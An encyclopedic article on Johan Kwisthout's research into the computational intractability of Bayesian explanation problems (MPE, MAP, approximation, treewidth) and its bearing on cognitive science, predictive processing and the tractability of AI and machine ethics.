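# Johan Kwisthout on the computational intractability of cognition, and the argument that human-like AI cannot be learned

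## Kwisthout's career and the difficulty of finding the most probable explanation, 2005–2011

Johan Kwisthout is a Dutch computer scientist at Radboud University in Nijmegen who studies how much computation it takes to reason with uncertain information. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, gives strong reasons to think that some computations are possible in principle but out of reach for any brain or machine. Kwisthout has mostly studied this limit in one family of problems, those of finding the best explanation for a set of observations. In 2024, Iris van Rooij and five colleagues, who did not include Kwisthout, built on the same tradition to argue that human-like AI cannot feasibly be learned from data.

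Kwisthout was born in Breda in 1976 and worked as a software engineer at Observator Instruments in Ridderkerk from 1999 to 2005 while studying computer science at the Open University, according to Radboud University's *Personal Information* page. He then did a doctorate at Utrecht University from 2005 to 2009, where his supervisors included Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag. After postdoctoral posts in Nijmegen and a lectureship in Leiden, he became assistant professor at Radboud in 2016, associate professor in 2020 and full professor in January 2024. His chair is in Probabilistic Graphical Models, a family of methods that includes the Bayesian networks he studied in his thesis. His group now applies these methods mainly to clinical decision support and to computing that uses less energy.

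### What makes a computation intractable

A computer could in principle solve all the problems below by trying every possible answer and keeping the best one, but there can be too many answers to try. Sixty yes/no variables have about 10¹⁸ combinations, and a machine that checks a billion of them a second would need about 36 years to check them all. Ten more variables multiply that time by about a thousand, so a machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more variables in the same time.

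Compare a method whose running time grows with the cube of the input. Sixty variables cost 216,000 steps, and doubling the number of variables multiplies the cost by only eight. This is polynomial time, meaning running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, and complexity theorists take it as their touchstone of feasibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains. They call a problem intractable if it is solvable in principle but only with resources that grow too fast to be available for large inputs. (The standard is rough. A running time of n¹⁰⁰ is polynomial too, and useless.)

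Theorems of this kind are about Turing machines, which are idealised computers, so applying them to brains requires a further premise. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this premise the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, the thesis that no physical system on a human scale is exponentially faster than a Turing machine. Nobody can prove this, because it is a claim about physics. The most likely exceptions come from quantum mechanics, and brains are probably too large and too warm for those to matter. Massive parallelism doesn't give an exponential advantage either. In a brute-force search, a hundred billion processors running in parallel can handle only about 37 more yes/no variables than one processor can in the same time.

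For many problems, checking a proposed answer is easy even though finding one seems hard. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently discovered that some problems in NP are so general that every other problem in the class can be rewritten as a version of them. Rewriting one problem as another in this way is called a reduction. It proves that a fast method for the second problem would give a fast method for the first, so if the first is hard, the second is too. For example, a fast way to find a route through any subway network that visits each station exactly once could be used to decide whether three colours are enough for any given map. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP itself. No one knows a polynomial-time method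 for any NP-hard problem, and none exists unless P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, equals NP. Almost everyone in the field expects that the two classes are not equal.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It rules out a method that is fast on every input, but a great many inputs may still be easy. The encyclopedia gives the example of Tetris. Certain questions about the game are NP-hard, but the proof relies on block sequences designed to be hard, so it doesn't establish how hard the random sequences that players actually meet are. Psychologists face a similar difficulty because they rarely know how often a mind encounters the hard cases.

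One way to do better is to identify which feature of the input makes the problem hard. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved quickly whenever some named feature, the parameter, is small, even if the input is large. The running time must be at most f(k) · n^c, where n is the input size, k the parameter, c a constant and f any computable function. Any explosive growth in running time then comes only from k. For example, an algorithm with a running time of 2^k · n takes about a million steps on an input of size 1,000 with a parameter of 10.

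### Two kinds of best explanation

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables that defines the probability of every combination of their values. Arrows run from some variables (the parents) to others, never in a circle. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a full combination is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

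Kwisthout (2011) uses a fictitious medical example in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*. Metastatic cancer makes a brain tumour more likely and raises serum calcium, which Paget's disease can raise as well. A tumour affects headaches and memory, and a CT scan will probably reveal it. These seven variables have 192 joint combinations, but the network needs only 18 independent numbers to specify the probability of every combination. It needs so few because not every variable depends directly on every other. Headaches, for example, depend directly only on the tumour.

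Suppose a patient has severe headaches and memory trouble but a clean scan. The most probable explanation, or MPE, is the most likely combination of values for everything unobserved: cancer, Paget's disease, tumour and calcium. MAP (short for maximum a posteriori; Kwisthout writes "Partial MAP") is the most likely combination for only a chosen subset of these variables, such as cancer and Paget's disease. To find it, one adds up the probabilities over every possible state of the others, tumour and calcium.

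The two can disagree. Take a variable h that we care about and a variable i that we do not, with these joint probabilities:

| | i1 | i2 | Total for h |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| h2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The MPE is h2 with i1, since 0.4 is the largest single entry. MAP over h alone gives h1, which has a total probability of 0.6 across both values of i. The MPE doesn't include h1 only because that probability is split between the two values.

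A doctor nearly always wants MAP, and so does an engineer with a broken machine. Park and Darwiche (2004), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, point out that the engineer wants the most likely state of health of the components, not the signals passing between them. People often compute MPE instead because it is easier. But the components' values in the MPE answer are usually not their most likely configuration, and choosing the most likely state of each component separately usually doesn't produce that configuration either.

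### How hard the problems are

The proof that MPE is NP-hard starts from satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be made true or false so that the whole formula is true. For example, the formula "neither x1 nor x2, and not x3" becomes a network with one variable for each of x1, x2 and x3, each true with probability one half. The network also has a variable for every "or", "and" and "not", whose probability table copies the truth table of that operator. The evidence is that the operator at the top of the formula is true.

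Any combination that makes the formula false now has probability zero. In this example, only the combination with all three variables false has a nonzero joint probability with the evidence, which is 1/8. If a formula can't be satisfied, every combination has probability zero. So anyone who could quickly find the MPE in every such network could quickly solve satisfiability, and with it every problem in NP. Kwisthout notes that MPE stays hard even when every variable has two values and at most two parents.

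MAP is harder still. In MPE, you can compute the joint probability of a candidate explanation with a few multiplications. In MAP, you must also sum over all the variables left out of the explanation, and there may be exponentially many combinations of their values. Deciding whether such a sum exceeds a threshold is the typical problem of another complexity class, PP. The PP counterpart of satisfiability is to decide whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true, rather than at least one. Random sampling doesn't help in general, because for a formula with n variables the majority can exceed one half by as little as 1/2ⁿ, and detecting so small a margin takes exponentially many samples.

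Park and Darwiche proved that the yes/no version of MAP is complete for NP^PP, which means that it belongs to this class and is as hard as any problem in it. NP^PP contains the problems that an NP-style search could solve if it could get an instant answer to a PP question for each candidate. These answers would come from an imaginary helper called an oracle, which Kwisthout (2018) describes in *Finding dissimilar explanations in Bayesian networks* as a "magic sub-routine". MAP can be pictured as a search through exponentially many candidates, each of which needs an exponentially large sum. Park and Darwiche also showed that MAP remains this hard even in a network two layers deep, with no evidence, only yes/no variables, and every probability arbitrarily close to one half.

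In the thesis *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Networks*, Kwisthout (2009) determined the exact complexity of practical tasks that combine searching with summing, such as tuning a network's probabilities or listing several good explanations. These tasks are "not 'merely' NP-hard". The 2011 survey gives examples of such results. Finding the best explanation in the MPE sense is as hard as finding the shortest tour in the travelling salesman problem, and finding the k-th best, for arbitrary k, is considerably harder. The wording of a question can also affect its difficulty. Deciding whether some explanation has a *joint* probability with the evidence above a threshold is NP-complete, but the same question about its probability *given* the evidence is PP-complete, because one must first compute how probable the evidence was.

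### When the problems become easy

The survey also collects parameters that reduce the computation required, which makes it more useful to people who build models. The two main ones are the treewidth of the network and the probability of the best explanation.

| Problem | Restriction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MPE | low treewidth | tractable |
| MPE | highly probable best explanation | tractable |
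| MAP | low treewidth only | still NP-complete |
| MAP | highly probable best explanation only | still PP-complete |
| MAP | highly probable best explanation and low treewidth | tractable |
| MAP | highly probable best explanation and few summed-out variables | tractable |

Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A chain of sixty yes/no variables, each depending only on the one before, shows why this matters. For each value of the second variable, an algorithm can find the best value of the first and store the result. It can then drop the first variable, because the two stored numbers contain all the information about it that the rest of the calculation uses. Repeating this down the chain takes 59 small steps, instead of a search through about 10¹⁸ combinations.

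In a more densely connected network, removing a variable requires a table over all the variables it is still connected to, and the table grows exponentially with the number of variables in it. Treewidth measures how large the largest table must be, even when the variables are removed in the best order. The exact definition uses the graph formed by linking all parents that share a child and dropping the directions of the arrows. Overlapping groups of variables, arranged in a tree, cover this graph so that every linked pair shares a group and the groups containing any one variable form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest group minus one, in the arrangement that makes this number smallest. A tree has treewidth 1, and the medical network above has treewidth 2. The standard algorithms take time exponential in the treewidth but only linear in the number of variables.

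A highly probable best explanation helps for a different reason. An algorithm can build explanations one variable at a time, parents before children, multiplying in the table entries as it goes. The probability of a partial explanation never rises as variables are added, so a search for an explanation with probability above q can drop any partial explanation whose probability is q or less. The probabilities of partial explanations over the same variables sum to at most 1, so fewer than 1/q of them remain at any time, or fewer than ten when q is 0.1. Kwisthout quotes a running time of 2^(log q / log(1−q)) · n for an algorithm by Bodlaender and others. This bound is much looser (the factor at q = 0.1 is nearly four million), but it is also linear in the number of variables and shrinks as q rises.

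Here q is the joint probability of the explanation and the evidence, which can be tiny even when the explanation is certain given the evidence. This happens in the satisfiability network when only one combination survives, because its joint probability is only 1/2ⁿ. With sixty variables, the threshold would have to be about 10⁻¹⁸, and the pruning would save almost no computation. The guarantee for MPE is therefore good when the observations are fairly ordinary, and it weakens as they become more surprising.

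Low treewidth alone does not make MAP tractable, because MAP mixes summing and maximising, and their order matters. In the table of h and i above, summing over i first and then choosing the best h gives 0.6, the right answer. Choosing the best h separately for each i and then summing gives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which is not the probability of any single value of h. The variables being maximised must therefore come last, which rules out most of the orderings that keep the tables small. MAP remains NP-complete even on polytrees, networks with no loops once the arrows' directions are ignored, and even when all their variables are yes/no. De Campos (2020), in *Almost No News on the Complexity of MAP in Bayesian Networks*, reports experiments on Boolean trees, which are simpler still, that suggest some special cases may be tractable.

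High probability alone is not enough, because checking whether a single variable's probability exceeds a high threshold q can require solving an arbitrary summing problem. Kwisthout's construction takes any yes/no variable V in a large network and gives it a child C. The probability that C is true is slightly above q if V is true and slightly below q if V is false. C is then true with probability above q exactly when V is more likely true than false. Deciding this is PP-complete, however close q is to 1. When both conditions hold, high probability keeps the number of candidates small, and low treewidth makes the probability of each one quick to compute.

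### Is low treewidth necessary?

Engineers had long known that low treewidth is enough for efficient inference, the task of computing one variable's probability given the evidence, but it remained open whether low treewidth was also necessary. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag showed that, if the exponential time hypothesis is true, no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can perform inference efficiently when treewidth is high.

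The assumption is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, grows at least as fast as cⁿ for some constant c greater than 1. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, because a method for 3SAT that took more than polynomial but less than exponential time would refute the hypothesis but not P ≠ NP.

The proof is a reduction that must also keep the treewidth from rising much. Dániel Marx had already shown, under the same hypothesis, that constraint satisfaction takes a lot of computation when treewidth is high. In that problem, one assigns values to variables so that every pairwise constraint holds. Kwisthout and colleagues translated constraint problems into Bayesian networks, with one variable per constraint that is true when the constraint holds. They joined these variables with a logical "and" by arranging many small "and"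 variables along the tree of groups that defines the treewidth. A single "and" variable with every constraint variable as its parent would have raised the treewidth so much that the proof would show nothing about it. Their translation raises the treewidth by at most three. A fast inference algorithm for networks of high treewidth would therefore give a fast method for constraint problems of high treewidth, and contradict Marx's result.

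The running time depends on the size of the network raised to some power, and no general algorithm can make that power grow more slowly than t / log t, where t is the network's treewidth. The theorem covers only algorithms that work on any network. A fast method could still exist for a special class of high-treewidth networks with some other exploitable structure, such as graphs that can be drawn without crossing lines, but the authors left open whether such classes exist.

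The survey gives psychologists conditions to test. If a theory holds that people compute an MPE or a MAP explanation, Kwisthout asks whether the situations in which they succeed plausibly have low treewidth or one explanation that is clearly the most probable. Saying that the mind only approximates does not avoid the problem, because approximation is also NP-hard in general. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues applied this approach early on in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, a study of how observers infer other people's goals from their actions. In the model they examined, inference is hard in general when the person observed pursues many goals in parallel, but becomes tractable when one combination of goals is highly probable. This is a prediction about reaction times and errors, and people who solved the supposedly hard cases quickly and accurately would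 be counterexamples to the model.

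## Whether approximation makes Bayesian models of the mind feasible, 2011–2022

In the 2000s, psychologists increasingly described the mind with Bayesian models, in which a person weighs possible explanations by how probable they are given what the person has observed. The proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's annual meeting contained five Bayesian papers in 2000 and more than a hundred papers and posters in 2010. The models fit behaviour well in small experiments. One predicts which goal an observer will attribute to a figure moving through a maze, and another predicts a co-worker's next action from the movements so far.

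According to many of these models, the mind computes an MPE or a MAP explanation, and both problems are NP-hard. People make such inferences quickly in everyday situations, which are far more complicated than a maze, yet the models need an unrealistic amount of time for anything but toy examples. Kwisthout and van Rooij call this the tractability paradox in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* (2013).

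### The tractable cognition thesis

The paradox is a problem only if theories of the mind must be consistent with limits on computation. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud, defended that principle in the dissertation *Tractable cognition* and the article *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008). The thesis concerns theories that specify which output the mind produces for each input, but not how the brain produces it. Because a brain is a finite physical system, a theory that assigns it an intractable function must be wrong somewhere, however well it fits the data from small experiments.

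The two versions differ in what they count as tractable. The P-Cognition thesis requires polynomial time. Van Rooij considers this "overly restrictive", according to the abstract of a 2014 talk on the University of Groningen's *Grolog/AI event* page, and proposes the FPT-Cognition thesis instead. It accepts any function that is fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice.

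Suppose a theory implies that inferring a colleague's intentions takes 2^k · n steps, where n is the number of relevant facts and k the number of goals the colleague may be pursuing at once, and that no polynomial-time method exists. This theory is inconsistent with the P-Cognition thesis but consistent with the FPT-Cognition thesis when colleagues have few goals. The FPT-Cognition thesis also predicts that people will become slow or inaccurate as k rises. *Tractability and the computational mind*, a survey of evidence on how people learn categories, process meaning and reason about one another, describes several cases in which the P-Cognition thesis fails and the FPT-Cognition thesis succeeds. But in one case of social reasoning, the tasks that people find hard are not the ones that are computationally hard.

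### Why approximating is also hard

In response to the paradox, Bayesian modellers such as Nick Chater and Adam Sanborn argue that the mind only approximates the computations the models describe, by using heuristics, drawing samples or settling for a satisfactory explanation.

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) replied in a short letter to the journal *Cognitive Science*, titled *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*. They agree that brains probably use all kinds of quick and dirty methods, but deny that this is enough to make a model tractable.

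Their argument starts from the model as modellers usually state it, in which the mind finds the most probable explanation (MPE) for any set of hypotheses, any observations and any network connecting them. Finding an explanation that is nearly as probable is also NP-hard, and so is finding one with a probability of at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1, however small. In the networks that encode logical formulas, any explanation with nonzero probability satisfies the formula, so a fast method that always found one would solve satisfiability quickly.

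Yet modellers run sampling programs that finish quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues explain this as a mismatch between the model, which covers all inputs, and the program, which does well only on inputs with some helpful property. The modeller's job is to find that property, prove that it makes the problem tractable, and restrict the theory to inputs that have it. Low treewidth is one such property for MPE. It makes exact computation fast as well, so once the theory is restricted, approximation may not be needed.

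This conclusion is milder than the title suggests. It refutes the inference from "the brain approximates" to "the model is feasible", but it doesn't refute any Bayesian model, since a modeller who can supply the missing restriction can keep the model for the inputs that matter. A worst-case result also doesn't show that everyday inputs are hard.

### What "approximate" can mean

Part of the trouble is that the word has several meanings. Suppose a lamp goes out, and the only possible causes are a broken bulb and a blown fuse:

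| Bulb | Fuse | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| broken | fine | 0.48 |
| fine | blown | 0.46 |
| broken | blown | 0.06 |

The best explanation is that the bulb is broken and the fuse is intact. The second-best is 96% as probable but wrong about both the bulb and the fuse, so anyone who acted on it would replace the fuse and still have no light. The explanation in the last row is right about the bulb but only an eighth as probable as the best one.

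Kwisthout and van Rooij distinguish value-approximation, which finds an explanation almost as probable as the best one, from structure-approximation, which finds one that matches the best explanation on most variables. Expectation-approximation very probably returns the best explanation, but there is no guarantee about the answer when it fails. Kwisthout (2015), in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, adds rank-approximation, which returns one of the m best explanations.

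All four kinds of approximation are intractable in general. For structure, no polynomial-time method can guarantee the correct value of even a single variable unless P equals NP. The lamp example can illustrate the proof for rank. If the result of a fair coin toss is made part of the explanation, the broken bulb appears twice at the top of the list, with heads and with tails, at 0.24 each, and the blown fuse follows twice at 0.23. A method that always returned one of the two best explanations would therefore always find the broken bulb. If the coin is replaced by a variable with m equally likely values, a method for finding one of the m best explanations becomes a method for finding the best one, so it can't be fast in general either. A fast and reliable expectation-approximation would mean that randomised algorithms could efficiently solve every problem in NP, which complexity theorists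 think very unlikely.

Kwisthout and van Rooij ask modellers to say which kind of approximation they mean and, if it is intractable in general, which parameters they believe are small in real life. Modellers should then prove that small values make the approximation tractable and, hardest of all, give evidence that the values really are small. For low treewidth, Kwisthout and van Rooij argue indirectly that programs that learn networks from data overfit less when they keep treewidth low, and people seem to avoid overfitting too, so people's mental networks may also have low treewidth. This is a reason to look for direct evidence, but nobody has measured the treewidth of a belief system.

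### Ignoring what rarely matters

Kwisthout's own attempt to meet these demands relies on the fact that most background details make no difference to an explanation. If Mr Jones left home on time but is late for work, his train is probably delayed. The colour of his coat matters only in bizarre cases, such as one in which a bank robber mistook him for a policeman and shot him. Yet computing MAP requires summing over coat colours and every other unobserved detail in the network.

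Kwisthout's *Most Frugal Explanations in Bayesian Networks* (2015) proposes summing over only the background variables that seem relevant. The method picks random values for the rest and finds the best explanation given those values. It can do this once, or many times and take a majority vote. The most frugal explanation is the one that is best for the most combinations of values of the variables treated as irrelevant.

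His running example is ALARM, a network for monitoring patients under anaesthesia. It has 37 variables, of which eight are diagnoses, 16 are possible observations and 13 are background variables. When two pressure readings are high and everything else looks normal, the MAP explanation is that the patient has lost blood volume and has no other problem. If one sums over five of the background variables and samples the other eight, this explanation is the most probable one for 31% of the sampled combinations, more than any other. If one sums over three more, it is the most probable for every combination of the remaining five, so a single random guess about those five gives the same answer as summing over them.

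The vote can also pick the less probable explanation, because it doesn't count the margin of each win. For example, suppose a background variable has three equally likely values. Under two of them, explanation A has probability 0.4 and B has 0.3, but under the third, A has 0.1 and B has 0.6. B is more probable overall, by 0.4 to 0.3, but A wins the vote two to one.

In general, finding the most frugal explanation exactly is even harder than MAP, because it requires searching through the candidate explanations, counting the combinations in which each one wins, and summing over the relevant variables within each combination. Approximating it is NP-hard too. But expectation-approximation becomes tractable when treewidth is low, each variable has few values, few variables are relevant, and one explanation wins much more often than the others. If an explanation wins against the only alternative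 in 85% of samples, ten samples are enough to keep the chance of error below 10%. If the two win almost equally often, the number of samples needed can be exponential.

Exact computation remains infeasible even under these favourable conditions, because identifying the winner with certainty requires checking more than half of exponentially many combinations. Approximation therefore helps, but only in combination with the restrictions. Kwisthout and van Rooij called approximation "neither panacea nor placebo" in 2013, when they reached the same conclusion about an earlier version of the method that did no summing.

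Kwisthout also tested the method on random networks of 40 variables, with five to explain and five observed. The table compares its answers with the true MAP explanation, averaged over 91 networks.

| Background variables summed over | Probability relative to MAP | Average rank | Wrong variables out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66% | 25.9 | 2.05 |
| the five most relevant | 82% | 10.7 | 1.30 |
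| about 15 of 30 | 91% | 4.6 | 0.79 |
| all with any measured relevance (about 16) | 92% | 4.1 | 0.75 |

A rank of 4.6 is good, given an average of about 209 candidate explanations. The exact method that relies on a highly probable best explanation would have been useless here, because the best explanation had an average probability of only 0.0245. At that probability, the method's running time includes a factor of roughly 2^150.

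Determining how relevant a variable is is also NP-hard. Kwisthout assumes that people rely on a rough guess, and gives an example in which bad guesses reduce the quality of the answer only gradually. In that network, summing over the 25 least relevant variables worked about as well as summing over the five most relevant. In a 2022 follow-up study on benchmark networks, he described the earlier results more cautiously, writing that the quality of the explanation "strongly depends on the accuracy of the partitioning". He had also conceded in 2015 that the method assumes it is already known which hypotheses and observations are worth considering. Making those choices may be a large part of what makes human reasoning impressive.

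### Bounding the chance of error

Ordinary fixed-parameter tractability describes sampling methods poorly. It allows running time to grow very quickly with the parameter, but a sampling method can stop after a fixed number of steps on any input, and on difficult inputs its accuracy falls toward that of a coin toss. In the treewidth paper, Kwisthout therefore introduced fixed-error randomized tractability, in which the parameter controls the chance of error.

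A yes/no problem belongs to this class if some randomised algorithm always halts in polynomial time, says "yes" with probability at most 1/2 when the right answer is "no", and says "yes" with probability 1/2 + min(f(k), 1/n^c) when the right answer is "yes". Here n is the input size, k the parameter, c a constant and f some function with positive values. The advantage over a coin toss may be small, but for a fixed k it can't shrink exponentially as the input grows. Repeating the algorithm polynomially many times can therefore make the answer as reliable as desired.

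His example is a network with no observations, in which one wants to know whether a single yes/no variable with no outgoing arrows is more likely true than false. An algorithm can sample the variables in order, parents before children, and count how often the last one comes out true. If its true probability is q, the number of samples needed for an error below δ is

N = ln(1/√δ) / (q − 1/2)².

For an error of 5%, ten samples are enough when q is 0.9, and about 15,000 when q is 0.51. The formula doesn't include the network's size or treewidth, although each sample takes longer in a larger network. By contrast, Kwisthout proves that approximating the same problem by value, structure or rank requires low treewidth, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true.

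The restriction to networks without observations matters a lot, because people normally explain things they have observed. The simplest way to take an observation into account is to discard every sample that contradicts it. In a network that encodes a formula with sixty variables and a single solution, only about one sample in 10¹⁸ would be left. Kwisthout did not find an algorithm of this kind for MAP in general.

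Kwisthout's colleague Nils Donselaar proved in *Probabilistic Parameterized Polynomial Time* (2018) that a complexity class based on Kwisthout's proposal has a robust definition, and that certain approximate versions of Bayesian inference are complete for a closely related class.

In *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022) study how many values must be held in working memory at once while generating a sample, if each value is forgotten once all the variables that depend on it have been sampled. This number is at least as large as the treewidth. They show that, with this number as the parameter, deciding whether a probability is above zero is among the hardest problems in a class called XNLP. Michał Pilipczuk and Marcin Wrochna conjecture that no deterministic algorithm can solve the hardest problems in that class with modest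 limits on both time and memory. If the conjecture is true, the large tables that exact algorithms build are probably unavoidable.

The same paper implies that inference could be hard even if people only ever think about a handful of things at once. Suppose you want to find five people on a list of a thousand who all know one another. A Bayesian network can represent this with five variables that can each be any person on the list, ten that check the pairs, and one that combines the checks. The network has only sixteen variables, but there are about eight trillion possible groups of five. Bodlaender and colleagues use this construction to prove that inference is probably not fixed-parameter tractable for the number of variables alone. A small network is guaranteed to be easy only if the number of values each variable can take is also limited.

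### Sampling, limited resources and evolution

Defenders of sampling can reply that people often need very little accuracy. If one option is right with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, someone who always picks the likelier option is right 70% of the time. Someone who acts on a single sample from these beliefs is right 58% of the time, and a majority vote over three samples raises this only to 61%. When samples take time, stopping after one or a few can be sensible. Edward Vul and colleagues argued similarly in *One and done?* (2009). Kwisthout and van Rooij accept that a few samples suffice in certain situations, but answer that deciding by majority vote remains intractable in general. The arithmetic also assumes that a person can draw samples from the right distribution, and drawing even one may take exponentially long after an unusual observation.

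A theory does not avoid intractability just by claiming, as some modellers do, that people only behave *as if* they computed the best explanation. Any process that quickly gave the right answer on every input would solve an NP-hard problem, whatever steps it took. In a 2018 article on "as if" explanations, van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues therefore apply the tractability constraint to such theories too, and describe how they could satisfy it.

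A more ambitious defence, the resource-rational view, changes the standard of rationality. It counts a mind as rational if it makes the best use of limited time and computing power, so we should expect shortcuts. The philosopher Arnon Levy doubts that the mind approximates Bayesian inference, for reasons that have little to do with complexity. In *Approximating Bayes?* (2025), he examines three things it could mean to approximate one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with each. But in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* (2023), he allows that the resource-rational view may well be sound as a method.

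An account of the mind that relies on shortcuts still has to explain where the good ones come from, since finding the best shortcut for a given brain and environment is itself a hard search. A common answer is that evolution found them. Patricia Rich, Mark Blokpoel, Ronald de Haan and van Rooij object, in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), that this moves the intractability to evolution instead of removing it. Evolution has had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, but even 10⁴⁰ trials would be enough to try every combination of only about 133 yes/no design choices. The objection is strong against the view that evolution is an all-purpose optimiser, but weaker against the view that it only had to find decent shortcuts for the environments that actually existed. Anyone who holds the second view still has to explain what made those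 shortcuts easy to find, which is the same kind of explanation that the 2011 letter required of Bayesian modellers.

### From minds to machines

In 2019 van Rooij, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and Wareham published a textbook on the approach, *Cognition and Intractability*. It teaches theorists to use reductions to show that a proposed capacity is NP-hard (classical complexity analysis) and to look for the features of the input that make it hard (parameterized analysis).

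These methods also apply to machines, since the theorems concern any computer. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) applied the fixed-parameter version of the thesis to artificial intelligence. The philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, extends this kind of analysis to machines meant to reason morally. If a machine must choose the plan with the best consequences and has ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, it has 10²⁰ plans to compare, even before considering uncertainty or what other agents will do. Stenseke finds that rule-based and virtue-based ethics run into tractability problems as well, so a moral machine has to give up some optimality for speed.

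## The computing costs of predictive brains and brain-like hardware, 2012–2026

While Kwisthout and van Rooij were arguing with Bayesian modellers about approximation, neuroscientists were developing a theory that seemed to make the dispute unnecessary. According to this theory, predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its input through a hierarchy of levels and revises its model when a prediction fails. When you watch a colleague in the office kitchen, a high level might represent the hypothesis that she wants coffee. A lower level then predicts that she will pick up a cup, and the lowest levels predict what your eyes should see. Each level compares the prediction with the input from below and passes up only the mismatch, called the prediction error. If she walks out instead, the error travels up the hierarchy until a new hypothesis at some level accounts for it.

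Karl Friston and others worked out the mathematics, mostly for perception and movement. The philosopher Andy Clark extended the theory to all of cognition and wrote that it "effectively implements a computationally tractable version" of the Bayesian brain. The idea is attractive because a brain that processes only the surprising part of its input would seem to have less to compute.

Blokpoel, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2012), in *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesible?*, replied to Clark's article before it appeared in print. To get from a prediction error to a better hypothesis, the brain has to find the most probable causes of what it observed. This is the MAP problem again, and it remains intractable for arbitrary networks even when the prediction and the error are known. If the brain's causal models are very simple, with mostly independent variables, quick methods that improve a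 hypothesis step by step may work. But when causes interact, these methods can stop at a hypothesis that is better than similar ones but far worse than the best. Blokpoel and colleagues conclude that a brain that is both Bayesian and fast must have models of intermediate complexity. They suggest that evolution may have produced the right constraints, but they don't identify them.

### Detailed predictions and safe ones

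Friston's models usually described predictions with bell curves, which suit quantities such as the position of a hand. In *To be precise, the details don't matter* (2017), Kwisthout, Bekkering and van Rooij instead examined predictions that are probability distributions over separate categories, such as "coffee" and "tea". The uncertainty of such a prediction depends partly on how finely one divides the possibilities. Predicting whether a die will land odd or even involves one bit of uncertainty, the same as predicting a coin toss, while predicting the exact number involves about 2.6 bits.

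Suppose your colleague takes coffee with probability 0.4, tea with 0.3, water with 0.2 and nothing with 0.1. The uncertainty of this distribution, measured by its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, is 1.85 bits. If you predict only whether she will take a drink, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. Predicting that she'll have a drink is right 90% of the time, but you learn only 0.15 bits when it comes true, compared with 1.32 bits for predicting coffee, which is right 40% of the time.

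The size of the prediction error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted distributions:

D = Σ Pr_obs · log₂(Pr_obs / Pr_pred).

For an outcome observed with certainty, the prediction error is −log₂ of the probability that the prediction gave it. A brain that only tried to keep this error small could therefore make its predictions ever vaguer. The prediction "something will happen" is always correct but uninformative. Adding detail to the model also reduces the error, for example by including the time of day if your colleague drinks coffee only in the morning. Kwisthout and colleagues consider it an open empirical question how the brain balances reliable predictions against informative ones.

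Not every prediction error should change the model. Someone who falls the first time they ice skate has a lot to correct, but a coin landing heads requires no correction because the model already included that uncertainty. Predictive processing theorists therefore weight each error according to how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

### What each step costs

Kwisthout published a first analysis of the computational complexity of these steps in 2014, and he and van Rooij published a fuller one in 2020. They represent each level of the hierarchy as a Bayesian network in which hypothesis variables have no parents, prediction variables have no children, and intermediate variables connect the two. The prediction variables of one level are the hypothesis variables of the level below.

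Supporters of the theory disagree about whether the brain keeps whole probability distributions or settles on the single most probable answer, so Kwisthout and van Rooij analyse both versions of every step. The results are the same for both, except that the single-answer version can be made tractable in one additional way.

| Step | What the brain must find | In general | Restrictions that make it tractable |
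|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | what the current hypothesis implies for the level below | NP-hard | low treewidth, few values per variable, few prediction variables |
| Error computation | the difference between prediction and observation | polynomial time | none needed |
| Belief updating | the hypothesis that best explains the observation, taking prior probabilities into account | NP-hard | low treewidth, few values per variable, few hypothesis variables |
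| Belief revision | the hypothesis that minimises the error, ignoring prior probabilities | NP-hard | as for belief updating |
| Model revision | new probabilities in the network that minimise the error | NP-hard | similar restrictions, and few probabilities to adjust |
| Adding observations | values of unobserved variables that would minimise the error | NP-hard | similar restrictions, and few variables to observe |
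| Intervention | actions that minimise the error | NP-hard | similar restrictions, and few variables to act on |

Only the subtraction step is easy in general. The other six steps remain NP-hard even if every variable is yes/no and each level has only one hypothesis variable and one prediction variable, because the intermediate variables between those two can still encode an arbitrary logical formula.

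Belief revision also stays NP-hard when the initial error is as close to zero as you like. This result bears most directly on the intuition behind Clark's claim, that a brain whose predictions are nearly right has little work left. Sending only the errors may well save communication between levels, but it doesn't bound the search for a better hypothesis. (Kwisthout and van Rooij suspect that the same is true of model revision, adding observations and intervention, but they could not prove it.)

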